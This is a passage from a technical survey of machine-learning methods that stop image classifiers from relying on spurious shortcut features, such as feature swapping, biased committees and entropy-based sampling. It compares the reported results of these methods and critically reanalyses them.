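The swap creates useful counterexamples only if z_i holds the target and z_b the shortcut. To check this after training, Kim and colleagues compared the classifiers' predictions on original and swapped vectors. If C_i uses only z_i, its accuracy should not drop when z_b comes from another image. The table gives the accuracy of C_i on the target label and of C_b on the shortcut label, for example the digit associated with the colour. BAR has no shortcut labels, so C_b's accuracy cannot be measured there.

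| Dataset | C_i, original | C_i, swapped | C_b, original | C_b, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 76.08% | 71.40% | 98.07% | 94.29% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 35.63% | 35.14% | 74.16% | 76.46% |
| BAR | 65.20% | 38.96% | – | – |
| BFFHQ | 57.40% | 58.40% | 49.00% | 51.60% |

On Colored MNIST both classifiers lose only four or five points, so each relies mostly on its own half of the features. Kim and colleagues read the whole table as support for disentanglement because the swapped accuracies are mostly above those of an ordinary network, but the BAR results don't fit this reading well. There, C_i loses 26 points when z_b comes from another photograph, which leaves it barely above the ordinary network's 35.50%. Evidently, either C_i relies heavily on the scene information that z_b is supposed to hold, or z_b also encodes part of the action.

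If swapping doesn't reduce C_i's accuracy, then C_i doesn't use z_b, but z_i may still contain colour. A direct test would train a new classifier to predict the colour from z_i alone and see whether it fails.

The other evidence is visual. Kim and colleagues projected the vectors for Colored MNIST onto a plane with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together. The z_i vectors clustered by digit and the z_b vectors by colour. They also trained a decoder to turn z back into an image. When they kept z_i and replaced z_b, the colour changed and the digit stayed the same. This is fairly convincing evidence that the method separates digit from colour.

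The same kind of evidence is weaker for photographs. The BAR clusters were selected by hand. Diving pictures formed separate z_b clusters for indoor pools and open sky, but a single z_i cluster. On BFFHQ, the decoded faces changed gender with z_b and age with z_i, and the figure marks the examples in which age changes most clearly.

### What the swap does on faces

The BFFHQ row of the table does not fit well with those pictures. The dataset has two age classes and two genders, and C_b agreed with the gender on only 49% of the test images. That is close to chance, but its meaning depends on the test set. The ordinary network scored 54.40% on age and 45.60% on gender, which add up to exactly 100%. This would happen if every test face conflicted with the shortcut (young men and old women), because an answer that is right about age would then be wrong about gender.

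On such faces, a network would score 100% on the shortcut label if it used only gender and 0% if it used only age. C_b scores in the middle and is hardly more biased than the ordinary network, so it can't be a gender detector. z_b may well contain gender mixed with age, which would also explain the decoded faces.

The swap is then less precise than on the digits. When DFA joins the z_i of a young woman to the z_b of an old man, C_i has to predict "young" even though z_b carries some of the man's age as well as his gender. C_i's stable accuracy under swapping suggests that it learns to ignore z_b. But if z_i still contains "woman", the swap doesn't discourage C_i from using it, because "woman" and "young" go together in almost every training image. Only the weights in L_dis and L_swap discourage this.

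On BFFHQ, swapping is therefore probably closer to adding noise to half of the vector than to creating features of young men. In the ablation, it adds about 4.5 points over a row with a standard deviation of 2.46, and the small λ_swap also limits its influence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that complete disentanglement remains hard because conflicting samples are scarce and attributes such as age and gender are closely connected. They suggest that full separation may need modules designed for a particular kind of bias, which would bring back the prior knowledge that the method is meant to avoid.

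Sun, Jing and colleagues (2023) extend feature swapping from images to video clips in *General Debiasing for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*. The task is to predict how positive or negative the speaker is from words, sound and picture. In one of their datasets, the word "movie" is correlated with negative clips and a blue background with positive ones. They train a robust and a biased extractor for each channel and swap the biased vectors within each channel.

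Sentiment here is a number rather than a class, so GCE doesn't apply, and Sun and colleagues designed a counterpart for the absolute error. They give each clip a small weight when the biased extractors alone predict its sentiment well. As in DFA, the swap helps only to the extent that the biased vector holds the background and not the smile.

### Swapping in the image itself

In an earlier paper, *BiaSwap*, three of the same researchers tried to create the missing images directly (Kim, Lee and Choo, 2021). *BiaSwap* first trains a classifier with GCE, then scores each training image by the absolute difference between correctness (1 or 0) and the classifier's highest class probability. An image classified correctly with 95% confidence scores 0.05, and one misclassified with 95% confidence scores 0.95. Images above the average score count as conflicting and the rest as aligned.

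A second network, an autoencoder for image translation, then combines the content of an aligned image with the style of a conflicting one to generate a new image. The original autoencoder learns style by comparing randomly chosen patches of the generated image and the style image. BiaSwap instead chooses patches mostly from the regions the biased classifier relies on, which it finds with a class activation map that shows how much each location contributes to a class score. In one example, the generated image turns a young woman into a young man but keeps the sunglasses and smile. Finally, an ordinary network trains on the original and generated images without weighting the examples.

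The division into aligned and conflicting images is the fragile part. When 99% of images were aligned, the precision of this division was 97.54% on Colored MNIST but 60.70% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 65.52% on the faces. These figures average the precision for the two groups. Precision for the aligned group must be close to 100% because nearly every image is aligned, so precision for the conflicting group would be only about a fifth on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and a third on the faces. Most images classed as conflicting in these two datasets are therefore aligned, and using one to supply the style for another image of its own class only produces another aligned image.

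BiaSwap's clearest advantage over LfF is on aligned images. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 99% of training images aligned, BiaSwap reached 96.98% accuracy on aligned images, against 74.73% for LfF, and 32.54% on the unbiased test set, against 29.27%. Aligned images make up a tenth of an unbiased set, so these figures imply about 25% accuracy on conflicting images for BiaSwap and 24% for LfF. The same calculation gives a larger gap on Colored MNIST, about 82% against 71%. On BAR, where Kim, Lee and Choo had no conflicting training images to borrow a style from, BiaSwap scored 52.44% on conflicting test images and LfF scored 52.13%.

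They also compared BiaSwap with a method that repaints images in other textures without identifying the shortcut feature. This method scored 40.79% on Colored MNIST, below the ordinary network's 48.76%, and also did worse than the ordinary network on the faces. Random changes to an image are evidently not enough, but the repainting also made some digits unrecognizable, so the comparison doesn't show how much the biased classifier's guidance contributed. BiaSwap needs a generative model, and they expect its image translation to struggle with small training sets and combinations of several biases.

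### Blending contradictory pairs

Averaging two existing samples makes a new one with less computation. Mixup blends the pixels and labels of two random training images in the same proportions. In *SelecMix*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) instead choose pairs that contradict the shortcut. A pair can have the same label but different shortcut features, such as a green seven and a red seven, or different labels but the same shortcut feature, such as a green seven and a green three. If sevens are usually green, the red seven and the green three are the images that conflict with the shortcut.

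SelecMix pairs each image in the batch, which is probably aligned, with its most contradictory partner, which is probably conflicting. Each batch uses one of the two kinds of pair, chosen at random. The partner always makes up at least half of the blend, averaging three quarters, and the blend takes the partner's label. Hwang and colleagues describe the aligned images as noise added to the conflicting ones.

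The procedure also reuses the same partner often, which implicitly gives it more weight. Suppose that batches have 256 images, that 1% conflict and that SelecMix compares colours perfectly. A batch then contains about 0.25 conflicting images per class on average, so most searches find none and SelecMix blends two aligned images instead. When there is one, it becomes the partner of every aligned image in its class. Conflicting images would contribute the larger share of roughly 23% of the blends.

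Comparing shortcuts without labels requires a different kind of biased network. Hwang and colleagues train one with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class close together. They multiply each pair's term in the loss by the pair's probability to the power q, as GCE does for single images. Early in training such a network groups images by colour, and the extra factor keeps it doing so. Two images have similar shortcuts if their vectors point in similar directions.

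SelecMix's accuracy depended heavily on which biased network chose the pairs. Combined with LfF on Corrupted CIFAR-10, it reached 38.05% when LfF's GCE-trained f_B chose them and 43.68% when the contrastive network did. The second figure is about the same as the 43.35% it reached with the true shortcut labels. Hwang and colleagues argue that f_B did worse because GCE trains a network to draw boundaries between classes, which doesn't force images with the same shortcut to lie close together.

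The comparison also included new runs of LfF and DFA. Bias-conflicting images make up 1% of each of the two synthetic training sets and 0.5% of BFFHQ.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.51% | 26.10% | 56.20% |
| Random mixup | 46.19% | 25.48% | 52.80% |
| LfF | 78.64% | 33.50% | 65.60% |
| DFA | 80.20% | 33.80% | 61.60% |
| SelecMix | 83.55% | 41.87% | 71.60% |

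Random mixup does worse than no mixup, so the gain comes from how the pairs are selected. DFA, which swaps features, beat LfF by twenty points on Colored MNIST in its own paper, but here it leads by less than two, barely leads on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and trails by four points on BFFHQ. The difference comes largely from LfF, which scored 61.89% on Colored MNIST in the DFA paper and 78.64% in the new runs, probably because the DFA paper used a weakly tuned baseline.

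Hwang and colleagues attribute DFA's trouble on faces to disentanglement, which they call an ill-posed problem. They measured how well each method's biased network predicted gender in BFFHQ, and found 46.20% for DFA, 51.07% for LfF and 59.13% for their own method, SelecMix. The DFA result is close to DFA's own figure of about 49%. SelecMix's biased network was only slightly better than the others at predicting gender, yet SelecMix gained fifteen points over ordinary training. Some of that gain probably comes from regularisation by blending, although random mixup, which also blends, did harm.

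*Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation* (Morerio, Ragonesi and Murino, 2024) also blends images, but with learned proportions. The first stage divides the training set into presumed aligned and presumed conflicting images. One version trains an ordinary network to a chosen training accuracy and counts its errors as conflicting. *Just Train Twice* is similar, but stops after a chosen number of epochs. Another version uses the network's predictions over all epochs. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the correlation between the network's errors and the true division was about 0.6 when training accuracy reached 75%.

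The second stage blends images from the two groups in proportions chosen adversarially to make the blends hard to classify, while the classifier learns to classify them correctly. Morerio and colleagues aim for blends that are more neutral than either original image and for good accuracy on both aligned and conflicting images. They report better results than earlier methods on Corrupted CIFAR-10, Waterbirds, CelebA and BAR.

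All of these methods share LfF's assumption that the network learns the shortcut first, and they may do more harm than weighting if that assumption is wrong. If a network learned shape before colour, SelecMix would select same-class images with different shapes and different-class images with similar shapes, leaving the colours paired with their labels. Hwang and colleagues warn that in the worst case their method could make a classifier rely more on the shortcut.

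## Using a committee of biased networks

All of these methods depend on how well the biased network separates conflicting images from aligned ones. Two papers from 2022 found different faults in LfF's single biased network, f_B. Both proposed using a committee, a set of biased networks whose answers the method combines.

### Two faults in a single biased network

The first fault of a single biased network is that its errors are unstable. In *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained biased classifiers to predict hair colour on CelebA, with blond men as the conflicting images, and measured what share of each classifier's errors were blond men. This share varied widely with the learning rate, and even at a fixed learning rate it changed by up to four percentage points with the random initialisation. Pairs of classifiers that differed only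 in initialisation also disagreed about some of the blond men. With a single f_B, the images that f_D concentrates on therefore depend partly on chance.

Enrichment measures how well a set of weights targets the conflicting images. It is their share of the total weight divided by their share of the dataset. Ordinary training has an enrichment of 1. In the worked example for relative difficulty, the conflicting images make up 1% of the data and carry about 29% of the weight, so the enrichment is about 29. On CelebA, a committee had higher enrichment than a single classifier.

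The second fault is that f_B isn't biased enough. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, compared LfF's usual f_B with one trained to predict the true bias labels, colour or gender. The usual f_B was more accurate on unbiased test images, so it had learned part of the target. It also gave conflicting images smaller weights, and the resulting f_D was less accurate. On BFFHQ, the usual f_B got 55.84% of the test faces right, whereas a pure gender detector would score close to zero because the test set contains only conflicting faces.

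Lee and colleagues then used the true labels to find conflicting images and removed some of them from f_B's training set. They trained f_B on the remaining images with cross-entropy, and f_D on the full dataset. The table shows f_D's accuracy when 1% of the original images conflict. In Dogs & Cats, the animal is the target and its colour is the shortcut. The last row is for the usual LfF, which trains f_B with GCE.

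| Conflicting images left in f_B's training set | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58.48% | 62.10% | 53.10% |
| 80% | 66.47% | 69.88% | 61.18% |
| 60% | 73.87% | 73.96% | 71.00% |
| 40% | 77.87% | 77.60% | 75.38% |
| 20% | 81.58% | 79.36% | 79.22% |
| 100%, with GCE | 76.81% | 69.24% | 71.72% |

On BFFHQ, GCE helped about as much as removing a fifth of the conflicting images, and on Dogs & Cats about as much as removing two fifths. Removing four fifths helped more than GCE on all three datasets.

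f_B also needs enough aligned images to learn the shortcut. When Lee and colleagues cut both kinds of image to 20%, accuracy on Colored MNIST fell from 81.58% to 63.21%. That cut restores the original 1% share of conflicting images, so the proportion of conflicting images seems to matter more than their number.

### Weighting images by a committee's votes

Kim and colleagues' method, LWBC (learning with biased committee), replaces f_B with 30 or 40 small classifiers. It works as follows:

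1. Train a ResNet-18 on the training images without using their labels, then freeze it. This is self-supervised learning. The method they use, BYOL, teaches a network to produce similar features for differently cropped and recoloured copies of the same image.
2. Draw a small random subset of the training set for each committee member. On CelebA there are 40 members with 300 images each. The other datasets use 30 members, with 80 images each on a nine-class subset of ImageNet and 10 each on BAR.
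3. Train each member, a two-layer classifier on the frozen features, with cross-entropy on its own subset. This warm-up lasts three to five passes through the data.
4. For each image in a batch, count the members that classify it correctly and compute its weight.
5. Update the main classifier, which also has two layers on the same features, on its cross-entropy multiplied by the weight.
6. Update the committee, partly on its members' own labelled images and partly on the main classifier's predictions. Return to step 4 with the next batch.

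The weight is

w(x) = 1 / (k/m + α),

where k is the number of members that classify the image correctly, m is the size of the committee and α is 0.02. The table gives the weights for a committee of 40.

| Members that are correct | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 0.98 |

The constant α prevents division by zero and limits the largest weight to 51 times the smallest. If 1% of the images conflict with the bias and the committee separates them perfectly from the rest, they carry about 34% of the total weight. The first correct vote more than halves an image's weight, and each later one lowers it by less.

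LWBC biases its members without GCE, by training them on small subsets that mostly contain aligned images. If 1% of the images conflict, a subset of 300 contains three of them on average, and a subset of 10 contains none about nine times in ten. Small subsets also cause errors that have nothing to do with the shortcut. BAR has six kinds of action, so if the classes were equally common, any given action would be missing from about one in six subsets of 10 images. Members trained on those subsets would get the action's aligned images wrong too. The vote reduces this problem because different members miss different actions.

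### What the committee contributes

Kim and colleagues tested the parts of LWBC on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy rose from 38.5% with ordinary training on the frozen features to 64.1% with weights from one biased classifier, 81.3% with a committee, and 85.5% with the feedback in step 6. Going from one classifier to a committee also changed the data each classifier saw, and they separate the two effects in their supplement. They ran their experiments with three random seeds, and the table gives means and standard deviations.

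| Biased classifiers | Training data for each | Feedback from the main classifier | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 38.5 ± 4.1% |
| 1 | All images | No | 64.1 ± 2.4% |
| 1 | Random subset | No | 72.7 ± 11.7% |
| 1 | Random subset | Yes | 77.9 ± 3.1% |
| 40 | All images | No | 78.0 ± 4.3% |
| 40 | Random subsets | No | 81.3 ± 2.3% |
| 40 | Random subsets | Yes | 85.5 ± 1.4% |

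Training one classifier on a small subset of the images instead of all of them raised mean accuracy by almost nine points, but the result varied a lot from run to run. Using 40 such classifiers added about as much again and cut the standard deviation from 11.7 to 2.3 points. A single classifier with feedback did as well as 40 trained on all the images without feedback. The gain therefore comes from several changes, and the committee helps mainly by making the small-subset approach reliable. Accuracy rose with committee size up to about 40 members and changed little after that.

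The feedback is a form of knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's output probabilities. Each member imitates the main classifier on images outside its own subset. On CelebA, this imitation makes up 60% of a member's loss, and the rest comes from predicting the correct labels of images in its own subset.

LfF keeps f_B as biased as possible, whereas Kim and colleagues want the committee to become less biased over time. Once the main classifier gets an easy conflicting image right, the members learn to classify it correctly too. The image's weight then falls, so training can focus on harder images. But if the members imitated the main classifier perfectly, every image it got right would have a weight of 0.98, and little would stop it from returning to the shortcut. Training the members on their own small subsets probably prevents this by keeping them partly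 biased.

LWBC also depends heavily on its frozen features. With features from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 76.6%. With features from ordinary supervised training on CelebA, the average was 61.1% with a standard deviation of 24.4 points, so some runs must have failed badly. Kim and colleagues conclude that ordinary supervised features work poorly with their method. On BAR, most of the gain over ordinary training comes from the self-supervised features, and the committee adds little.

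LWBC needs no bias labels in training, but Kim and colleagues used them for tuning. For CelebA, they chose the settings and the stopping point by accuracy on a validation set that contains only conflicting images. Their candidate values for CelebA make up 17,640 combinations, although they don't report how many they tried.

### Cleaning the biased network's training data

Lee and colleagues use a committee for a different purpose. Their method, BiasEnsemble, keeps LfF's f_B and f_D but removes likely conflicting images from f_B's training set:

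1. Train five networks with GCE for 1,000 iterations each, starting from different random weights.
2. Let each network flag every training image whose correct class gets a probability below 0.99.
3. Discard any image that at least three of the five networks flag.
4. Train f_B with cross-entropy on the remaining images. Train f_D on the full dataset, with the usual relative-difficulty weights from f_B. f_B still scores the discarded images, although it never trains on them.

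The networks need different starting points because a shortcut such as gender consists of several visual cues. Lee and colleagues used heat maps to find which parts of a face each network relied on, and compared the maps with outlines of the facial features. The first network's highlighted area covered 98% of the lips and 5% of the eyebrows, while the fifth network's covered 18% of the lips and 74% of the eyebrows. A network that relies mainly on the lips may miss a conflicting image that another network would detect.

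The table shows unbiased accuracy, averaged over five runs, when about 1% of the training images conflict. For DFA, Lee and colleagues use the filtered set to train the shortcut encoder and its classifier. For BAR, they start from pretrained weights and add a few conflicting images to the training set, so the BAR figures here are higher than those in the DFA paper.

| Method | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats | BAR |
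|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.14% | 60.96% | 48.06% | 70.55% |
| LfF | 76.81% | 69.24% | 71.72% | 70.16% |
| LfF with BiasEnsemble | 81.17% | 75.08% | 81.52% | 73.36% |
| DFA | 79.99% | 66.00% | 65.74% | 70.33% |
| DFA with BiasEnsemble | 82.11% | 73.48% | 80.74% | 73.29% |

With BiasEnsemble, LfF and DFA are within two points of each other on every dataset, so much of the difference between them seems to come from how well each one's biased network works. On Colored MNIST, the gain for LfF shrinks to 0.39 points when 5% of the images conflict with the bias. On BFFHQ at 5%, plain LfF scores 79.80%, below ordinary training at 82.88%, and BiasEnsemble raises it to 85.48%.

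Lee and colleagues report the best test accuracy reached during each run. This favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates, and a developer without an unbiased test set couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked.

f_B did become more biased. On BFFHQ its accuracy on the conflicting test faces fell from 55.84% to 37.96%, and on Dogs & Cats from 36.3% to 13.42%. On BAR it only fell from 69.07% to 53.53%, so f_B still classified more than half of the conflicting photographs correctly.

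### How well the vote filters

Lee and colleagues counted how many images of each kind remained after filtering, first with one network and then with a majority vote of five.

| Dataset | Aligned images kept, one network | Aligned images kept, five networks | Conflicting images kept, one network | Conflicting images kept, five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 84.10% | 99.96% | 4.64% | 1.42% |
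| BFFHQ | 84.51% | 92.22% | 24.47% | 24.37% |
| Dogs & Cats | 85.89% | 88.60% | 12.00% | 9.50% |
| BAR | 97.24% | 98.39% | 60.00% | 51.42% |

On Colored MNIST the vote is almost perfect and leaves only about seven of the 491 conflicting images. On the faces, it keeps more of the aligned images than a single network does but removes no more of the conflicting ones. If the five networks made mistakes independently, each at the single-network rate, a majority vote would keep about 10% of the conflicting faces and discard about 3% of the aligned ones. The actual figures are 24% and 8%, so the networks tend to make the same mistakes. Voting can only cancel mistakes that differ between networks, such as those caused by random initialization.

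A stricter vote doesn't solve this. Lee and colleagues also tried requiring all five networks to agree. They say this version discards an image only if all five flag it, but their counts fit only the opposite rule, which keeps an image only if none flags it. On BFFHQ, it left 2.29% of the conflicting images but only 57.48% of the aligned ones, and accuracy dropped from 75.08% to 70.00%.

On BFFHQ, the majority vote discards about 1,480 aligned faces and 145 conflicting ones, so only about 9% of the discarded images conflict. A method that gave all the discarded images a large weight would mostly upweight aligned faces. These mistakes do little harm in BiasEnsemble, because f_B still has more than 17,500 aligned images to learn from, and the conflicting share of its training set falls from 1% to about 0.27%.

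LWBC sets its weights directly from the committee's votes, so the committee's mistakes on aligned images affect the main classifier's training. The graded weights limit the harm, because an image that half of the members classify correctly has a weight of only 1.9.

### Why averaging several biased networks isn't enough

A simpler idea is to train five copies of f_B alongside f_D and use their average probabilities in the relative-difficulty formula. Lee and colleagues found that this lowered LfF's accuracy on Colored MNIST from 76.81% to 66.73%. It changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points on BFFHQ and Dogs & Cats, and raised it by 1.6 points on BAR. Their explanation is that every copy still trains on the conflicting images and gradually learns the target from them.

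Averaging probabilities can also make the problem worse, because one copy that memorises an image lowers the image's weight even if the other four remain biased. Suppose four copies give the correct class of a conflicting image a probability of 0.02, while the fifth has memorised the image and gives 0.99. The average is 0.21, so the cross-entropy is 1.54, compared with 3.91 if all five gave 0.02. With the f_D from the earlier worked example, the image's weight falls from 0.76 to 0.56.

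Kim and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since 40 classifiers trained on all the CelebA images did much better than one (78.0% against 64.1%). But these classifiers had only two layers on top of frozen features, whereas Lee and colleagues trained full networks for 50,000 iterations. Small classifiers on fixed features are probably less able to memorise individual images. Training on small subsets also helps LWBC because its weight is sensitive to a single correct vote, and most members never train on the true label of any given conflicting image.

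### Other ways to use several networks

*Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses only two biased networks, which clean each other's training data in every batch. If both networks are confident about an image's label, both train on it. If neither is confident, both skip it. If only one is confident, it has probably memorised a conflicting image, so the method reverses that network's update to make it forget the image. Each image's score is one minus the probability of its label, averaged over both networks and all passes through the data. Averaging over the passes removes the need to choose the best moment to stop training. An earlier version of the method, *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment* (2021), reports that more than two networks give slightly better results but need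 more computation.

Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, use three networks to make a short list of conflicting images as accurate as possible. They score each image by its self-influence, an estimate of how much the loss on the image would change if it were left out of training:

self-influence = gᵀ H⁻¹ g.

Here g is the gradient of the image's loss, and the matrix H describes how the total loss curves around the current weights. If H were the identity matrix, the score would be the square of the gradient length that Ahn and colleagues use. Jung and colleagues compute the score only for the last layer, after training a network with GCE for five epochs. They take the 100 highest-scoring images in each class, repeat this with three random initialisations, and keep only the images on all three lists. This raised the precision of detection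 by 16.11% on average. They then use the remaining images to fine-tune a biased network. Keeping only the shared images suits this step because aligned images listed by mistake would reinforce the bias, but it also drops any conflicting image that one of the networks misses.

### A biased council for medical images

*Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (Luo, Huang et al., 2024) applies the idea to X-rays and CT scans. Its council consists of several classification heads on one shared network. Each head trains with GCE on a random subset of the data, and the method averages their outputs.

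They object to weighting rules such as LfF's and LWBC's because a network can overreact to the conflicting images. In one of their datasets, most X-rays with pneumonia come from one collection and most healthy ones from another. If a network concentrated only on the conflicting images, it could classify them all by reversing the shortcut and predicting "healthy" for the collection that usually contains pneumonia.

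Their loss is meant to avoid this by making the debiased network agree with the council where the council is right and disagree where it is wrong. Let p and r be the probabilities that the council and the debiased network give to the correct class. For a task with two classes, the loss is

L = −p ln r − λ(1 − p) ln[r(1 − p) + p(1 − r)],

where λ sets the strength of the disagreement. If the council is confidently right, p is 1 and the loss is −ln r, which is ordinary cross-entropy. If it is confidently wrong, p is 0 and the loss is −λ ln r, which is cross-entropy multiplied by λ. With a confident council, the method therefore reduces to a weight of λ on the council's errors and 1 on everything else, much like *Just Train Twice*. The values of λ that Luo and colleagues chose for the pneumonia data fit this reading. They used 5, 10 and 100 when aligned images outnumbered conflicting ones by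 10, 20 and 100 to one.

They also prove that, if the committee relies only on the shortcut, their loss reaches its minimum when the debiased network uses the target attribute. Ordinary cross-entropy has the same minimum, because the target attribute always matches the label, so the proof doesn't explain why their loss would work better.

Luo and colleagues test seven combinations of dataset and bias. They measure performance by the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above one without it, so guessing gives 50%. In the pneumonia task with 99% aligned images, ordinary training had an AUC of 99.03% on aligned images and 4.93% on conflicting ones, so it ranked the conflicting patients almost exactly backwards. The council method had an AUC of 75.11% on aligned images and 81.20% on conflicting ones, while LfF had 77.50% and 64.38%. Averaged over all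 seven combinations, the AUC on all test images was 80.42% for the council method, 78.44% for DFA, 76.66% for LfF and 73.81% for ordinary training.

Luo and colleagues discuss LWBC but don't compare against it, so we can't tell from their results whether their loss improves on LWBC's weights. Their council also varies from 2 to 128 heads across datasets, with no obvious pattern, so Kim and colleagues' finding that about 40 members are enough may not carry over to other data.

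### Recent alternatives

More recent work also combines several sources of evidence about the shortcut, though not always several networks trained to be biased. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) proposes candidate biases from several representations of the same images, then tests each candidate in the features of the model being corrected. Like a committee, this method is meant to reduce the noise from any single source.

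Other researchers still use a single biased network. *Bias In, Bias Out?* describes its label-free results on CelebA as competitive with those of LWBC and LfF. Ciranni and colleagues also use the network they train on synthetic images to group real images for Group DRO. They treat an image as bias-conflicting if the network misclassifies it.

### Cost and variation between runs

BiasEnsemble's five short training runs add only 5,000 iterations to LfF's 50,000. They need no extra memory, because the networks train one after another and the method keeps only their predictions. Lee and colleagues trained plain LfF for 5,000 extra iterations to check whether longer training explained the gain. It reached 76.96% on Colored MNIST and 75.06% on Dogs & Cats, well below the 81.17% and 81.52% with BiasEnsemble.

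LWBC's committee members also take little compute to train, since each has only two layers, and they aren't needed after training. The main computational burden is the self-supervised training of the feature extractor, which Kim and colleagues say usually takes longer to converge than supervised training.

In Lee and colleagues' results, the clearest effect of a committee is more stable training. On Dogs & Cats, LfF's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.56 points over five runs. Filtering with one network increased this to 6.63 points, and filtering with five reduced it to 1.13. On Colored MNIST, the standard deviation fell from 4.56 points for plain LfF to 0.68 with five networks. It changed little on BFFHQ, from 2.07 to 2.29 points, which fits the finding that the networks make the same mistakes on faces.

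LWBC's committee doesn't remove the variation either. Kim and colleagues acknowledge noticeable fluctuations on CelebA, which they attribute to the random choice of subsets. With heavy makeup as the target instead of hair colour, LWBC reached 51.28% on the conflicting images with a standard deviation of 5.74 points, compared with 45.48% and 4.43 points for LfF.

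## Data on which the method goes wrong

Even if f_B's errors are stable, a high loss doesn't show why an image is hard. LfF gives the image a large weight on the assumption that the shortcut points to the wrong class. That assumption fails when labels are wrong, when every training image agrees with the shortcut, when the shortcut is weak or absent, and when there are several shortcuts.

### Wrong labels

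Suppose most sevens are green, and an annotator mislabels a green seven as "three". f_B predicts "seven" from the colour, so its loss is high. A real green three has the same colour and the same label, so a network that uses only colour has the same loss on both images. f_D should learn from the real three but not from the mislabelled seven, yet both get large weights. GCE makes this worse because it keeps f_B from fitting wrong labels, so the loss on them stays high.

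Relative difficulty gives only slight protection against mislabelled images. In the worked example, f_D gave a conflicting image's correct class a probability of 0.3, and the image's weight was 0.76. Once f_D has started to read shapes, it might give the mislabelled seven's label, "three", a probability of only 0.05. The higher loss lowers the weight to 0.57, but the influence on f_D, W(1 − p), is about 0.54 for both images. If f_D later memorises the wrong label, the weight rises towards 1.

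Ahn and Yun (2022) tested this in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* by redrawing some training labels at random. On Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting images, redrawing 10% of the labels gives about 4,860 of the 54,000 images a wrong label, while only 540 images are conflicting. The table gives test accuracy. DENEB is their method.

| Dataset | Conflicting images | Labels redrawn | Ordinary training | LfF | DFA | *Just Train Twice* | DENEB |
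|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 10% | 39.24% | 29.87% | 31.49% | 63.24% | 91.81% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 50% | 70.13% | 57.97% | 69.20% | 77.16% | 94.55% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 10% | 25.43% | 24.51% | 22.52% | 23.75% | 26.05% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 50% | 31.86% | 29.68% | 28.35% | 24.52% | 35.32% |
| BAR | – | 10% | 54.37% | 53.62% | 55.80% | 55.67% | 62.30% |
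| BFFHQ | – | 10% | 71.38% | 54.35% | 67.44% | 70.18% | 75.24% |

LfF did worse than ordinary training in every row. The label noise may not explain the whole gap, because Ahn and Yun tuned all methods on validation images that were also biased and partly mislabelled. In a separate test, though, they ran the original LfF and DFA code with its original settings and changed only the labels. Both methods did worse than ordinary training on Colored MNIST, even with a small share of wrong labels.

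Cleaning the labels first doesn't solve the problem, because methods that remove mislabelled images also pick out images that are hard to learn. In Ahn and Yun's tests, these methods discarded many conflicting images along with the mislabelled ones. When Ahn and Yun multiplied the loss on the conflicting images by 50, the cleaning methods kept them, but this requires knowing which images conflict. Ahn and Yun concluded that a method should find the conflicting images without using the labels, and emphasise them before it cleans the labels.

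DENEB does this in three steps:

1. Train a biased network with cross-entropy for a few passes through the data. After that, keep training it only on images with low losses, which are mostly aligned and correctly labelled.
2. Compute the entropy of the network's output for each image. Entropy is low when the network is sure of its answer, whatever the label says.
3. Train the final network on batches that sample images in proportion to their entropy, using a loss that tolerates wrong labels. GCE worked best here, in the role for which Zhang and Sabuncu designed it.

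If the biased network gives "seven" a probability of 0.98 on the mislabelled green seven and the remaining 0.02 to one other digit, the entropy is about 0.10. If it gives "seven" 0.6 and "three" 0.4 on a green three, the entropy is about 0.67, so that image appears about seven times as often in the final network's training.

A network that used only colour would be equally sure of "seven" on both images, so their entropies would be the same. Entropy can therefore separate them only if the biased network, f_B, has also learned something about shape, whereas LfF works best when f_B has learned only the shortcut. In Ahn and Yun's histograms, entropy did separate conflicting from aligned images, whether or not the labels were right.

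The DENEB paper tests a version that computes entropy from a network trained with GCE at q = 0.7, as in LfF, and this version beat ordinary training under label noise. The complete DENEB method trains its biased network with cross-entropy. Both versions replace relative difficulty with sampling by entropy. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 10% of labels redrawn, DENEB's gain is 0.6 points, which is within the variation between runs.

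### No conflicting images

When every training image is aligned, f_B and f_D can both reach almost zero loss from the shortcut alone, whatever weight each image has.

Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, trained eight existing methods on four such datasets. Their comparison includes LfF, BiasEnsemble, DFA, SelecMix and DeNetDM, but not LWBC or *Just Train Twice*. They chose the final version of each network by its accuracy on held-out training images, which are also fully aligned. Each table cell gives accuracy on conflicting test images, then on aligned ones.

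| Method | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.6% / 100.0% | 38.0% / 99.3% | 20.0% / 97.3% | 21.7% / 95.1% |
| LfF | 1.1% / 100.0% | 39.5% / 97.9% | 30.4% / 83.5% | 39.9% / 83.5% |
| LfF with BiasEnsemble | 0.7% / 100.0% | 34.2% / 90.5% | 40.1% / 71.6% | 63.1% / 48.4% |
| DFA | 0.8% / 100.0% | 35.1% / 98.0% | 23.8% / 91.2% | 38.0% / 90.5% |
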